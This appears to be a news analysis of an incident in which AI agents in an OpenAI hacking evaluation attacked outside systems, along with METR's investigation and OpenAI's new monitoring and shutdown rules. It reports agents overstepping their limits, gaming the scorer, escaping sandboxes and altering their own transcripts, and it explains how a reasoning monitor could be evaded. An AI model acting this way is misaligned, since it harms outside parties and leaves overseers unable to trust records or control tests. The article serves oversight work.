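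OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block attacks, since a blocked agent can't show what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, because the agent's score stays the same unless somebody steps in. OpenAI attributes the gap in monitoring to its historical focus on employees' coding work rather than research. The coding agents had access to the company's real projects, while a sandbox with no internet access presumably looked safe.

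OpenAI also tested how much its ordinary customer safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. That is a much larger effect than adding prohibitions had in Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, although it came from the prompt and software together. OpenAI's auto-review, a second model that checks actions needing extra permission before the agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions the company examined. With 700 agents attacking for days, even a few missed actions could have been enough for an attack to succeed, so the prompt and the reviewer would have worked best alongside a person able to shut the test down.

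### Agents that tried to alter the record

Monitoring depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents did extensive research into changing or deleting their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had managed in some places to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases METR saw were small in scale.

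OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may be compatible if OpenAI keeps another record of the commands where the agents can't reach it, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Any developer that relies on transcripts needs a separate record to compare them with.

The agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the scorer. Both findings support monitoring written reasoning for now, but the method works only if models keep writing down what they are about to do. If an agent left its plan out of its reasoning, a monitor could judge only its actions, which can look harmless one at a time, as they did with the earlier long-running model.

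Some agents recognised the activity on the board as an attack and refused to join. One wrote that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking". In the examples OpenAI published, none of these agents alerted a person. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. Such training might have prevented much of the trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

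### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model can use tools in training or testing. The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described above, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. The company says this came at significant cost and delayed its research.

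The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. The most important change may be that the people on duty are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the test carried on because nobody decided to stop it. The new rule lowers the threshold for stopping a test, but it also means interrupting more harmless ones.

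An hour's delay would have been acceptable in the July attack, since the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but the same delay would be too long to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown, and is building software that ends a test if the person it pages doesn't respond. This follows Bainbridge's advice for processes that can fail faster than a person can react.

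Shutting down a model completely also took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind the attack, but six days later it found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic. It is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company.

The new rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff could still have called the alert a false positive, reasoning that ExploitGym is meant to involve attacks. OpenAI therefore plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to decide which teams must take part in the response and who can stop or restart a test. These definitions could matter more than a better monitor, because each of the first three warnings reached someone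 who didn't have all the relevant information or didn't see a reason to stop.

OpenAI is also adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls still work. If these checks included staged misconduct by an agent, the company could measure how its staff respond as well as how its monitor does, much as airports test screeners with fictional threats. The useful figures would be the share of staged cases that led to a pause and how long each pause took to happen.

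### Investigation by outsiders

Almost everything known about who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI. METR examined the agents' behaviour, but not the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that they kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

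Their work still added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main driver of the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but expected that the scorer might reject them. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer. The difference between the two accounts affects what a monitor should look for, because one trained to spot stolen answers might overlook an agent that is studying the scorer.

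The investigation also showed how hard it is for people to review agents' actions after the fact. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, including experiments. Few organisations could afford to examine routine incidents this way.

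The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. According to the article, METR also said that Anthropic had reported similar cases of agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR's own assessment had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. A shared log could help the staff on duty at one company recognise a pattern that another had already seen. It would also have helped within OpenAI, where one team saw the message board in May and company leaders handled the July outage.
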